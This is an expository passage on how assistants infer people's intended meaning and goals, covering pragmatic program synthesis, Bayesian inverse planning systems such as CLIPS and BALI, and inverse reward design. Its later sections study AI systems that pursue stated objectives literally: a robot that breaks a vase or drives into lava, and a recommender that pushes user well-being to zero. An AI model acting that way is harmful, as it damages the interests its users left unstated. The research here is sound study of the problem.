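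The odds in favour of "0s, then any 1s" depend on how we think the user chose 01. If we ignore this, the odds are even. If the user picked at random from the examples that fit, the size principle makes the odds 3 to 2, because "0s, then any 1s" fits two of the three strings and "any string" fits all three. If the user was trying to be informative, the odds are 2.2 to 1.

### A prior hidden in the list of examples

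The pragmatic listener prefers "0s, then any 1s" to "any string" by 2.2 to 1 whether the user types 00 or 01. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) proves that, given a single example, the pragmatic listener always ranks the patterns in the same order, skipping those that don't fit. The order stays the same because each step of the calculation multiplies a whole row or a whole column by a constant. Multiplying a row doesn't change the order of the patterns within it, and multiplying a column changes one pattern's weight by the same factor in every row.

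In this case, the listener with a flat prior gives exactly the same answers as a literal listener with prior probabilities of 63, 25 and 11 per cent. Those figures depend on which examples the designer thought a user might give. If we add the string 11, which fits only "any string", the odds against "any string" after 01 rise from 2.2 to 1 to 3.4 to 1. The designer doesn't have to guess which patterns are popular, but still has to decide which examples the user was choosing between.

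With several examples, the order can depend on which examples the user gave, and then no fixed prior reproduces it exactly.

### Tests with people

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Pu, Ellis and colleagues built a pragmatic *synthesizer*, a system that finds a program from examples. Its programs draw patterns of coloured chickens and pigs on a seven-by-seven grid, with pebbles in the remaining squares. There are 17,976 patterns and 343 possible examples, each giving the contents of one square. The system assumes that the speaker chooses examples one at a time, each to be informative given the earlier ones.

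Forty-eight people tried to convey ten patterns to two "robots", one literal and one pragmatic. After each symbol they placed, the robot showed them its current guess. They needed an average of about 5.3 symbols with the pragmatic robot and about 8.1 with the literal one, and 77 per cent found the pragmatic robot easier to work with. With the literal robot, people often had to place pebbles around the pattern to show where it ended, whereas with the pragmatic one they could mark opposite corners.

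The literal robot had no useful prior, so this comparison doesn't show that pragmatic inference beats a good ranking. Pu and colleagues also tested a hand-written prior that favoured patterns with fewer animals, then those with fewer kinds of animal. A synthesizer using this prior needed 3.8 examples on average, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic synthesizer. But the examples came from a simulated speaker that behaved exactly as the pragmatic synthesizer assumed, so this small advantage may be overstated.

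Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, ran a similar study with 30 people and 350 regular expressions over strings of 0s and 1s. Their baseline picked at random from the expressions that fitted the examples. They couldn't use the shortest matching expression, because `[01]*` fits every set of matching strings and would always be chosen.

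Half the participants could give only strings that the target expression should match. They succeeded on 57 of 60 tasks with the pragmatic synthesizer and 29 of 60 with the baseline. On 23 per cent of the tasks with the baseline, they ran out of possible examples and still failed. The other participants could also give strings that the expression should *not* match, and they succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time with both synthesizers. Across both groups, people needed a median of two examples with the pragmatic synthesizer and five with the baseline. Pragmatic inference mostly spared them from thinking up counterexamples, which they found hard.

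These domains are small because the calculation compares every program with every example. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu, 2022) reduces the computation by splitting each grid pattern into separate choices, such as the left edge, the right edge and the colours, and running the inference on each choice independently. With a simulated informative speaker, this factored version did as well as the full calculation. It did worse on examples that people had given to the full version, perhaps because they had adapted to that version's guesses. The same split improved the literal listener's results on human examples, which suggests that people convey one feature at a time.

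A single fixed ranking can also replace much of the calculation. Pu and colleagues (2024) derived one from simulated conversations, then tested it by replaying examples that people had given to the pragmatic synthesizers. On the grid patterns, the full calculation identified 92 per cent of the targets, the better of two learned rankings 87 per cent, and the literal listener 15 per cent. On regular expressions, the figures were 82, 68 and 13 per cent. A prior over programs could therefore capture most of the gain from modelling the speaker, even when people gave several examples.

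Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) moved on to more realistic regular expressions, with letters as well as digits, in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*. One neural network generated examples, another guessed the expression, and the researchers trained both on the examples that the speech-acts calculation rated most informative. In tests with 11 people and 340 expressions, the resulting synthesizer succeeded within ten examples 66.1 per cent of the time, compared with 43.4 per cent for one trained on random examples and 58.7 per cent for one further trained on 400 sets of examples written by people. When the target was a 4 followed by at least two As, the synthesizer trained on random examples guessed "at least one A". The one trained on informative examples got it right, as we'd expect if a user who wanted to allow a single A would have shown one.

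### When the speaker isn't trying to inform

All these inferences assume that the user chose the example to be helpful. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The person takes the pavement. Suppose someone who only wants to get there would walk on the grass half the time if it were allowed. A robot that starts with even odds should then put the probability that the grass is allowed at 1/3. But someone who wanted to teach the robot that the grass was allowed would have walked on it, so a robot that assumes it is being taught concludes that the grass is forbidden. It will be certain and wrong whenever someone who is allowed on the grass, and isn't trying to teach, takes the pavement.

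Misreading a teacher as an ordinary person is a less serious mistake. Milli and Dragan prove that when person and robot share a goal, the expected payoffs rank as follows:

teacher, pragmatic robot ≥ teacher, literal robot ≥ ordinary person, literal robot ≥ ordinary person, pragmatic robot

In the proof, the first inequality holds because a pragmatic reading is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because teaching helps a literal robot, or at least does no harm. The third holds because a literal reading is the best response to an ordinary person.

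They then used data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved across a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and also earned the learner's points. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the costly colours at least as accurately as the pragmatic robot. The model of teaching described only 70 per cent of these people better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. In simulations, mixing the two kinds of behaviour in that proportion lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, too small a drop to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

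Pragmatic inference probably worked so well for the synthesizers partly because people saw a guess after every example and could adjust. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 2024 replays also covered examples that people had given to the *literal* regular-expression synthesizer, and the pragmatic one would have identified 88 per cent of those targets, compared with 28 per cent for the literal one. Another likely reason is that people type examples only to convey a pattern, whereas participants on the grid were also earning points for their own route. If so, pragmatic inference is safer with deliberate examples than with behaviour that happens to be visible.

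A system can avoid assuming that users choose informative examples by choosing the examples itself and asking only for the answers, as Chan and Cotterell do. The number of questions then depends on the intended program's prior probability. If that probability is one in a thousand and every answer provides at least one bit of information, their bound is nine questions. This works equally well with users who would make poor teachers, but it needs a good prior, a requirement the pragmatic approach was meant to avoid.

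### Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa

An assistant that deals with many people has to learn whose omissions carry information. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which a language model builds structures from coloured blocks. Two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, each give 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. For example, a speaker may ask for three blue blocks and then for a stack of two more, without naming a colour. The usual inference is that the new blocks should also be blue. That kind of inference is always right for Pia, but it is right for only four of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. The model sees the correct structure after each attempt, so it can learn the difference.

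In one experiment, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. In another, they could ask a question before building.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the usual inference with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Made the usual inference with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Fall in confidence with Lisa | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
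| Questions to Lisa | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were allowed | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini made the inference less often with Lisa, while Claude made it just as often. Claude's choice may have been reasonable, because a model that can't get clarification still has to build something, and a reading that is right a third of the time may be the best guess available. But its confidence should have fallen a good deal, and it barely fell. When the instructions were complete, all three models stayed accurate and confident with both speakers, so they correctly kept trusting what Lisa actually said.

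Questions are a better test, because a model that assigns the inference a low probability can ask instead of guessing. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question took off 5. Asking therefore scores higher on average whenever the inference has less than a 75 per cent chance of being right. Asking earns a net 5 points with either speaker, while the inference earns 10 on Pia's incomplete instructions and loses an average of 3.3 on Lisa's. Once a model has learned what the speakers are like, it should never question Pia and should ask Lisa about every omission.

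None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence the most, but it asked almost no questions. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every omission, and Claude asked both about most of them. In an earlier version of the game, the 40 people who asked any questions did so more often with Lisa (37.1 per cent of trials) than with Pia (27.5 per cent), even though nobody answered them.

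When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, all three described Pia as easier to follow. They said this was because Lisa left out more information. In fact, both speakers left out the same amount, but Pia left information out only when the context supplied the answer.

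## Ambiguous requests from someone already acting

"Can you get the door?" could refer to any door in a building, but when the speaker is carrying a box towards one of them, a helper knows which to open. The speaker's route is informative because people usually walk towards what they want, not because the speaker chose it to communicate. To use this evidence, an assistant needs a model of how people act on their goals, whereas the pragmatic synthesizers relied on a model of how people choose examples.

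### Working back from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another's behaviour through *Bayesian inverse planning*. An observer expects others to plan approximately rationally given their beliefs, and uses Bayes' rule to infer their goals from their actions. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already applied the idea in a simple animated world, both to infer an agent's goal and to predict what the agent would do when its surroundings changed.

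The calculation needs a prior over goals and a likelihood for each action. The usual likelihood is the *Boltzmann* model of approximate rationality:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(−β Q(s, a, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) is the cost of reaching goal g from situation s if the next action is a, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the cheaper option. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person almost always takes the cheapest route. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of each action in turn gives the posterior:

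P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

Suppose someone at a junction can reach a yellow gem in 6 steps by going right or in 8 by going left. If they want the yellow gem and β = 1, they go right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. If they want another gem that is 8 steps away by going right and 6 by going left, they go right with probability 0.12. One step to the right therefore favours the yellow gem by about 7.4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the ratio would be only 1.2 to 1, because a careless walker's steps reveal little. The model assumes that people make large mistakes less often than small ones, so it can mislead an observer about someone with a consistent bias.

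### Which red key?

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) extended this approach to people who talk while they act. Its system, CLIPS, helps a player reach one of four coloured gems in a grid of locked doors. CLIPS can fetch keys and unlock doors, each of which needs a key of its own colour. In one puzzle, the player asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys.

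CLIPS first computes a joint plan for each gem, covering what both the player and the assistant should do. It assumes that the player has such a plan in mind and expects the assistant to carry out its part. This avoids an endless regress in which each reasons about what the other thinks they are thinking.

Next, CLIPS calculates how probable the player's words would be under each plan. It assumes the player mentions up to three of the plan's more noticeable steps, and it writes these as a command that gives a key's colour but not its identity. Plans that use Key 1, Key 2 or Key 4 can therefore all produce the command "hand me a red key". A language model, prompted with 18 examples of commands and matching sentences, then estimates the probability that someone with that command in mind would say "Can you pass me the red key?" The researchers used models without instruction tuning because tuned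 models tend to give overconfident probabilities.

The table shows a worked example of the request with invented numbers. The yellow, green and blue gems each need a different red key, and the red gem needs a blue one. The player has just taken one step to the right, towards the yellow and red gems. Each gem starts with a probability of 1/4.

| Gem | Key needed | P(step right) | P(words) | Product | Posterior |
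|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Key 2 (red) | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.264 | 77% |
| Green | Key 1 (red) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 | 10% |
| Blue | Key 4 (red) | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 | 10% |
| Red | Key 3 (blue) | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 3% |

The words alone would leave three gems tied at about 33 per cent, and the step alone would leave yellow and red tied at 44 per cent, so only the two together point to Key 2.

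CLIPS counts the player's words and moves as evidence but not its own moves. The assistant chooses its moves without knowing the player's plan, so they contain no information about it. Suppose the plan for the yellow gem has the assistant moving on nine turns out of ten, while the plan for the red gem, which the player can reach alone, has it waiting on nine turns out of ten. If the assistant waits because it is unsure, and then counts its waiting as evidence of the player's plan, the odds shift by 9 to 1 towards the red gem. After two such turns they have shifted by 81 to 1, and the assistant is nearly certain that the player needs no help. An outside observer watching two people follow a shared plan would be right to count both people's moves, because both people know the plan.

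### Acting before the goal is certain

CLIPS doesn't have to settle on one goal before it acts. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a = Σ P(g | evidence) × Q(s, a, g)

Suppose the player reaches the gem in 10 steps if the assistant fetches the right key and in 20 if it fetches the wrong one. If the assistant fetches Key 2, the player needs 0.77 × 10 + 0.23 × 20, or about 12.3, steps on average. If it fetches Key 1 or Key 4, the player needs about 19 on average.

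This rule sometimes favours an action that is not the best one for the most probable goal. In another puzzle, the player asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS chooses Door 3, because it leads to both the blue gem and the green one. Suppose blue has a probability of 60 per cent and green 40 per cent. Unlocking Door 2 gets the player to blue in 10 steps but to green in 20, while unlocking Door 3 gets the player to either in 12. Door 2 is better for the more likely goal, but its expected number of steps is 14, compared with 12 for Door 3.

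The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 of these puzzles and asked 100 people to judge some of them. The literal assistants in the table looked for any action that satisfied the words, without considering the player's goal. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was given the rules and the final picture of each puzzle.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of its help that was right | Share of the right help it gave | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
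|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | not measured |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, cheapest reading | not applicable | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, random reading | not applicable | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | not measured |

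The literal assistant that did the least work needed to satisfy the words of the request is the closest thing here to Occam's razor. It was only slightly better at choosing the right help than one that picked a matching key or door at random, and its plans were no shorter. One reason is that people often ask for less than they need. In one puzzle, the player asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

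These figures probably overstate CLIPS's performance a little, because the researchers wrote the puzzles and simulated a player who planned much as CLIPS assumes. The comparison with GPT-4V is also out of date. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) used an enlarged set of two-player puzzles of the same kind. Judgements by o3, a later OpenAI model, correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the paper's own inverse planning system and 0.36 for GPT-4o.

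### What the list of goals contributes

CLIPS has a uniform prior over the goals on its list, but the list itself is a strong prior because any goal not on it has a probability of zero. The list contained four gems in the grid puzzles and 6 to 12 household tasks in a second set of tests.

In one of the household tasks, someone puts three plates on the table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" CLIPS has to infer that they want three of each. Its list for this scene has 12 goals: plates alone, plates with cutlery, or plates with cutlery and bowls, each for one to four people. In every goal that includes cutlery, the numbers of plates, forks and knives match, so the list excludes a dinner with a separate salad fork for each person. CLIPS still has to infer whether the table is for three or four. The person's actions help, because someone laying a table for four might well have put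 out the fourth plate before asking.

In the household tests, CLIPS, which combines words and actions, gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. All three methods used the same list of 12 possible goals, so the gain came from combining the evidence. The list is why the methods could do so well with so little evidence. Occam's razor can't choose among the 12 goals, because the code that matches a uniform prior gives them all descriptions of equal length.

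### Guessing a word from a few blocks

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people infer someone's goal without a short list of possible goals. In their game, Block Words, a player watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word they are spelling. The answer can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks allow, so each puzzle had between 145 and 807 candidates.

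The model's prior came from how often each word appears in ordinary text, flattened so that rare words kept a reasonable chance. If we assume the usual formula, the best setting took the fourth root of each frequency, so a word 10,000 times as common as another started out only 10 times as probable. Without the flattening, the model matched people's guesses much less well. People evidently don't expect the words in a game to follow their frequencies in books and web pages. A learned prior can therefore mislead if its records come from a different activity, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest basing the prior on the guesses people make in the game.

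Their model doesn't consider every word. After each move, it uses letter statistics to complete the fragments on the table, much as autocomplete would. If someone has put an "i" on top of "nk", it may propose "pink". Inverse planning then tests the proposal against the moves. If the next move puts a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" becomes improbable, because someone spelling it would now have to take the "t" off again. A newly proposed word gets the weight

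weight = P(word and moves) / Q(word)

where Q is the probability of proposing that word. Dividing by Q stops a word from gaining weight just because it is easy to think of. The model then keeps a small sample of candidates, favouring those with more weight, and repeats the process after the next move.

The researchers compared the model with 100 people, each of whom played 8 of the 16 puzzles. They scored the similarity between two sets of guesses on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means every word has the same probability in both.

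| Compared with people's guesses | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Proposals filtered by inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Inverse planning over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Proposals without inverse planning | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people's guesses | 0.44 |

The differences between the models are small, and the researchers had tuned the settings to fit these same guesses. The puzzles in which a later move made the obvious completion irrational provide stronger evidence. People were considerably more accurate on these than the proposals alone, so they must have been considering whether the moves made sense.

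Some puzzles were *garden paths*, in which the first moves seemed to spell one word but were only clearing the way for another. In one of these, people kept guessing "atom" and "custom" after the moves had stopped supporting them. The filtered model did the same when it kept only two candidates. With the same prior but more candidates, it tended to avoid the mistake, so in the model, at least, the error came from considering too few alternatives.

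### Language models that propose the goals

Letter statistics can suggest which word a person intends, but not which dinner or household chore. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use language models to suggest goals like these, because their training text describes most of the things people want.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, had GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about someone's taste in restaurants. For each hypothesis, the model estimated how likely the person was to make each possible move. Ordinary code then applied Bayes' rule, starting from a uniform prior. In one scene, the person passes a Chinese restaurant and walks on until a Japanese one comes into view. The Japanese restaurant is closed, so they go back and eat Chinese food. The system gave a probability of 48.4 per cent to the hypothesis that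 they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o judged the same 20 hypotheses directly, it gave that one 1.2 per cent.

In another test, Carol wants to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's birthday. She sees Alice choose food four times, but on three occasions illness or a lack of options prevents Alice from having what she likes. The direct approach gave 62.2 per cent of the probability to hypotheses that Alice prefers plain or comforting food, which is the simplest description of what she ate. Inverse planning gave less weight to the constrained choices and put 37.1 per cent on her real preferences for Thai and Indian food, compared with 4.7 per cent for the direct approach.

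A uniform prior over 20 sentences favors tastes that appear in more of them. If the model writes three versions of "Alice likes mild food" and one of "Alice likes Thai food", mild food starts with three times the probability of Thai food. The Block Words model corrects for this by merging duplicates and dividing by Q, but this is hard with free text because two sentences can overlap in meaning without matching. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotypes. A uniform prior would give those stereotypes the same probability as any other hypothesis.

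Ying and colleagues had a language model write the possible goals and the rules of the world from a description of the scene, then passed both to an inverse planning program. In one puzzle, a player walks past some keys to pick up a more distant one. People infer that the player wants gem B if each key works only once, but they consider gem A about equally likely if keys are reusable, because the distant key then opens the way to both. The program's answers changed in the same way. On two classic tests of how people infer others' desires, beliefs and costs, its answers correlated with people's at 0.75 to 0.87. When the language model answered the questions itself from the same goals and rules, the correlations fell to between −0.08 and 0.20.

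A proposed goal can also be a program. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) showed a robot one to three demonstrations of a task. A vision-language model proposed Python programs that described the aim, a planner scored how sensible the demonstration would be if each program were the goal, and the model revised its proposals using the scores. On shape-arranging tasks, the robot succeeded in new scenes 30 per cent of the time after one demonstration and 59 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the figures were 19 and 22 per cent.

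The system has an optional simplicity prior, but its likelihood can favour a longer program. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright all the way. The program "put the mug on the coaster" fits this demonstration and is shorter than "put the mug on the coaster and keep it upright". But if only one in twenty efficient ways of moving the mug keeps it upright, each such demonstration favours the longer program by 20 to 1, or about 4.3 bits. This is the size principle again, applied to movements instead of numbers.

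*CEMIR vs. FISER*, by Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), tests whether more description of a scene helps a robot interpret vague requests. The robot reads about a household, a person's recent actions and a request such as "hand me the dusty one", and has one attempt to find the right object. FISER prompts a language model to infer the person's goal before it chooses an action. CEMIR instead adds a generated description and picture of each action. The two methods showed no statistically significant difference across four models and 400 episodes.

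The type of ambiguity mattered far more. GPT-5, the strongest of the four models, succeeded on 81 to 83 per cent of literal requests but only about 18 per cent of those that required it to infer the goal from the person's actions. It succeeded 7 to 8 per cent of the time at the hardest level, which the benchmark's designers say nobody can fully resolve without strong priors over human preferences. Generated pictures contain no new information about what the person prefers. Asking the person could have supplied it, but the test did not allow questions.

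### When a question is worth asking

CLIPS can't ask questions either. It values each action as if it will know the goal from the next step onwards, so it never has a reason to pay for information. BALI, the system behind the kitchen robot that asked about red or white sauce, does weigh up whether to ask. A language model proposes dishes, scores how well each fits the person's words and actions, and adds or removes dishes as the cooking goes on. Ghose and colleagues have the robot ask when

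H > C × log n

Here H is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty, n is the number of plausible goals, and C is the penalty for interrupting. C is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum, which prevents a string of interruptions. The largest possible value of H is log n, so the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum, exceeds C. It picks the question whose answer should reduce H the most. For example, the answer to "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" distinguishes oatmeal from a parfait, while the answer to "Do you want fruit?" might not.

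This rule measures how uncertain the robot is, but not how much the uncertainty matters. In the red-key example, uncertainty is at 56 per cent of its maximum. Fetching Key 2 immediately would take an expected 12.3 steps, and if the player's answer would reduce that to 10, asking is worth up to 2.3 steps. In the two-door example, uncertainty is at 97 per cent of its maximum, but Door 3 is a good choice for both gems. Knowing the goal would reduce the expected number of steps from 12 to 10.8, so asking is worth at most 1.2 steps. BALI's rule would favour asking more strongly in the door example, even though the answer is worth about half as much there. Comparing the expected number of steps with and without the answer avoids this problem, but it requires an estimate of how bad each mistake would be.

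Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions, which needed about 23 steps on average. The simulated cook had one of 30 recipes in mind, and each unnecessary step counted as a mistake. In some versions the robot had the 30 recipes, and in others it also had records of the many orders in which a cook might carry out each recipe's steps.

| What the robot knew | Mistakes without questions | Mistakes with questions | Top guess right, without questions | Top guess right, with questions |
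|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list of recipes | 4.90 | 4.10 | 57.5% | 75.2% |
| The 30 recipes | 1.92 | 1.64 | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| The recipes and ways to cook them | 0.12 | 0 | 68.4% | 95.0% |

The figures with questions are for a small language model. A larger model reduced mistakes to 3.12 when there was no list. Asking about two questions per session made the robot's guesses much more accurate, but prevented fewer mistakes than giving it the list. Records of how people cook prevented most of the remaining mistakes, which suggests that many mistakes were about the method rather than the dish. A rival system that used only dialogue guessed the dish about as well as BALI did without questions, but made 13.44 mistakes.

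The simulated cook never made an error or changed dishes, and the recipes were ordinary pastas, stews, salads and breakfasts. Even without the list, the right dish was among the robot's top three guesses 98 per cent of the time, so the tests give little evidence about how the robot would handle someone who wants a dish the language model wouldn't guess.

### A goal that nobody proposed

Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the goals under consideration, so if the player's actual goal is missing, more evidence can make the assistant confident in the wrong one. Suppose the yellow gem is missing from the list in the red-key example. After the request and one step to the right, green and blue have about 45 per cent each and red has 11 per cent, so the assistant fetches a key for a gem the player is walking away from. If the player takes two more steps to the right, the assistant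 becomes 87 per cent sure of the red gem. With yellow on the list, the same steps would have made it 96 per cent sure of yellow.

Asking a question may not help if the assistant composes it from its list, because it will ask whether the player wants red, green or blue. An open question such as "Which gem do you want?" would work. Keeping some probability for "something else", with a likelihood that assumes nothing about the goal, would also work. Before rescaling, the products in the table add up to 0.345 with yellow on the list and 0.081 without it. An unusually low total is a sign that none of the listed goals explains the evidence well. This sign isn't visible in the posterior, because its probabilities always add up to 1.

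Proposing new goals as evidence comes in, as BALI and the Block Words model do, reduces the risk without removing it. Zandonati and colleagues checked whether the right program was among a system's top five or ten guesses on their shape-arranging tasks. With the planner's feedback, five guesses were enough to match people's accuracy with one. On the hardest tasks, the language model without feedback rarely proposed a plausible explanation, so it gained little from extra guesses and would not have gained from a better ranking.

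## Stated objectives that leave things out

In an example from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice asks a household robot to go to the purple door. A vase stands on the shortest route, and she forgets to say that she doesn't want it broken. The simplest reward function that captures her request rewards only being at the door, so a robot that maximises it takes the shortest route and breaks the vase.

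Giving the vase no weight often leads to the worst result for whatever the instruction omits, even though it sounds neutral. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a system whose score depends on only some of the things a person values, when everything the person values competes for a limited resource. They prove that if the system settles anywhere, everything the score omits ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could trade a little more of it for a higher score.

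One of their examples is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can't add up to more than 100 because users' attention is limited. The designers score only revenue and engagement because these are easier to measure. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no quantity can fall below zero.

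| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| After maximising revenue plus engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with diversity and well-being held at 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |

The system's own score rises from 6 to 14.1 while the total falls. If the system holds the unmentioned quantities fixed, the total rises instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in general, but the system has to know which quantities to hold fixed.

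### Lava on a map that had none

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. The engineer has only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later comes across lava.

*Inverse reward design* assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour on the maps they had in mind. Let w be the true weights on each kind of terrain and v the weights the designer wrote. Let φ(v) count the squares of each kind that the robot crosses on the training map when it follows v. Then

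P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Here w·φ(v) is the true value of the robot's behaviour on that map, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The likelihood has the same exponential form as the one for actions in inverse planning. Z(w) is the sum of this exponential over every reward function the designer could have written.

Suppose the training map offers one route over six squares of dirt and another over four squares of grass, and the designer can write a reward that selects either. Each dirt square carries a penalty of 1, and β is 1. If the true penalty for a grass square is 2, the designer chooses the dirt route with probability 0.88. If it is 1, the probability is 0.12. A reward that sends the robot over the dirt is therefore about 7.4 times as likely if the true grass penalty is 2 as it is if the penalty is 1.

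Neither route crosses any lava, so the formula multiplies the weight on lava by zero, both in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). The likelihood is the same whether a lava square costs 10 or earns 10. As long as the prior treats lava as independent of the other terrains,

P(lava weight | v) = P(lava weight)

The reward function may well contain a zero for lava, but that zero is no evidence that the designer is indifferent to it.

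Suppose the robot must choose between a direct route across two squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour across eight squares of dirt. Each dirt square has a reward of −1, and the prior makes it equally likely that each lava square has a reward of −10, 0 or 10. The average for lava is zero, so the direct route has an expected total of −2 and the detour −8. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore drives into the lava, as it would if it had taken the zero literally. To avoid this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw sample weights from the posterior and choose the route with the highest worst-case total across those samples. The worst case is −22 for the direct route and −8 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

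In their grid tests, this robot crossed lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It usually avoided lava even when it had only 50 raw sensor readings for each square and no lava detector. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious robot had to infer the true reward from routes planned over terrain that the classifier had already labelled, so it was harder to work out which sensor readings it should be unsure about.

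The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold in the researchers' example. This caution makes up for a prior that contains no knowledge about lava or gold. If the prior had given lava an average penalty of 5 per square, the direct route would have had an average total penalty of 12, and the robot could have avoided it by ordinary planning. Anyone who has read about lava and gold already has a prior like that, and would know to avoid lava and pick up gold.

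Worst-case planning also needs a zero point. If the designer shifts the scale so that one action always scores zero, the robot takes that action unless another is better under every sampled weight. The zero point therefore determines the robot's default behaviour. Setting it at the starting position makes the robot tend to stay put. Setting it at the average behaviour on the training map makes the robot look for similar behaviour on the new map. This last choice worked best in a preliminary comparison.

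### An unbroken vase as evidence

The designer's reward contained no information about lava, but the room Alice's robot enters does contain information about vases, because people have been walking around in it without breaking the vase.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on 30 per cent of trips across the room. The vase would then survive ten trips with probability 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. Someone who cared would almost always leave it intact. If the vase is unbroken after ten trips, that is evidence of about 35 to 1, or just over five bits, that Alice cares about it. This is enough to outweigh a simplicity prior that penalises the goal by five bits for including "and don't break the vase". *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot can infer from a pristine carpet that people have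 deliberately walked around it.

Shah and colleagues add up the probability of every history that could have led to the present state:

P(state now | w) = Σ P(history | w), over all histories that end in this state

They assume that Alice acted approximately rationally and, starting from a bell-shaped prior, look for the reward weights that best explain the state. The robot then maximises a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the one Alice stated. They compare this with following the stated reward alone, with penalising any change, and with *relative reachability*, which penalises actions that make other states harder to reach.

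| Situation | Stated reward only | Penalise any change | Relative reachability | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase is in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| A breakable toy train is moving around | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples need picking, but nobody says so | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| The train needs a battery, and the task includes this | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
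| The train needs a battery, but nobody says so | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| A vase is where Alice would never have walked | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The robot that penalised any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. The robot that used the state of the room inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, since two were already there. In the battery tests, it concluded both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the train was running and one battery was missing from the table, which fits either explanation.

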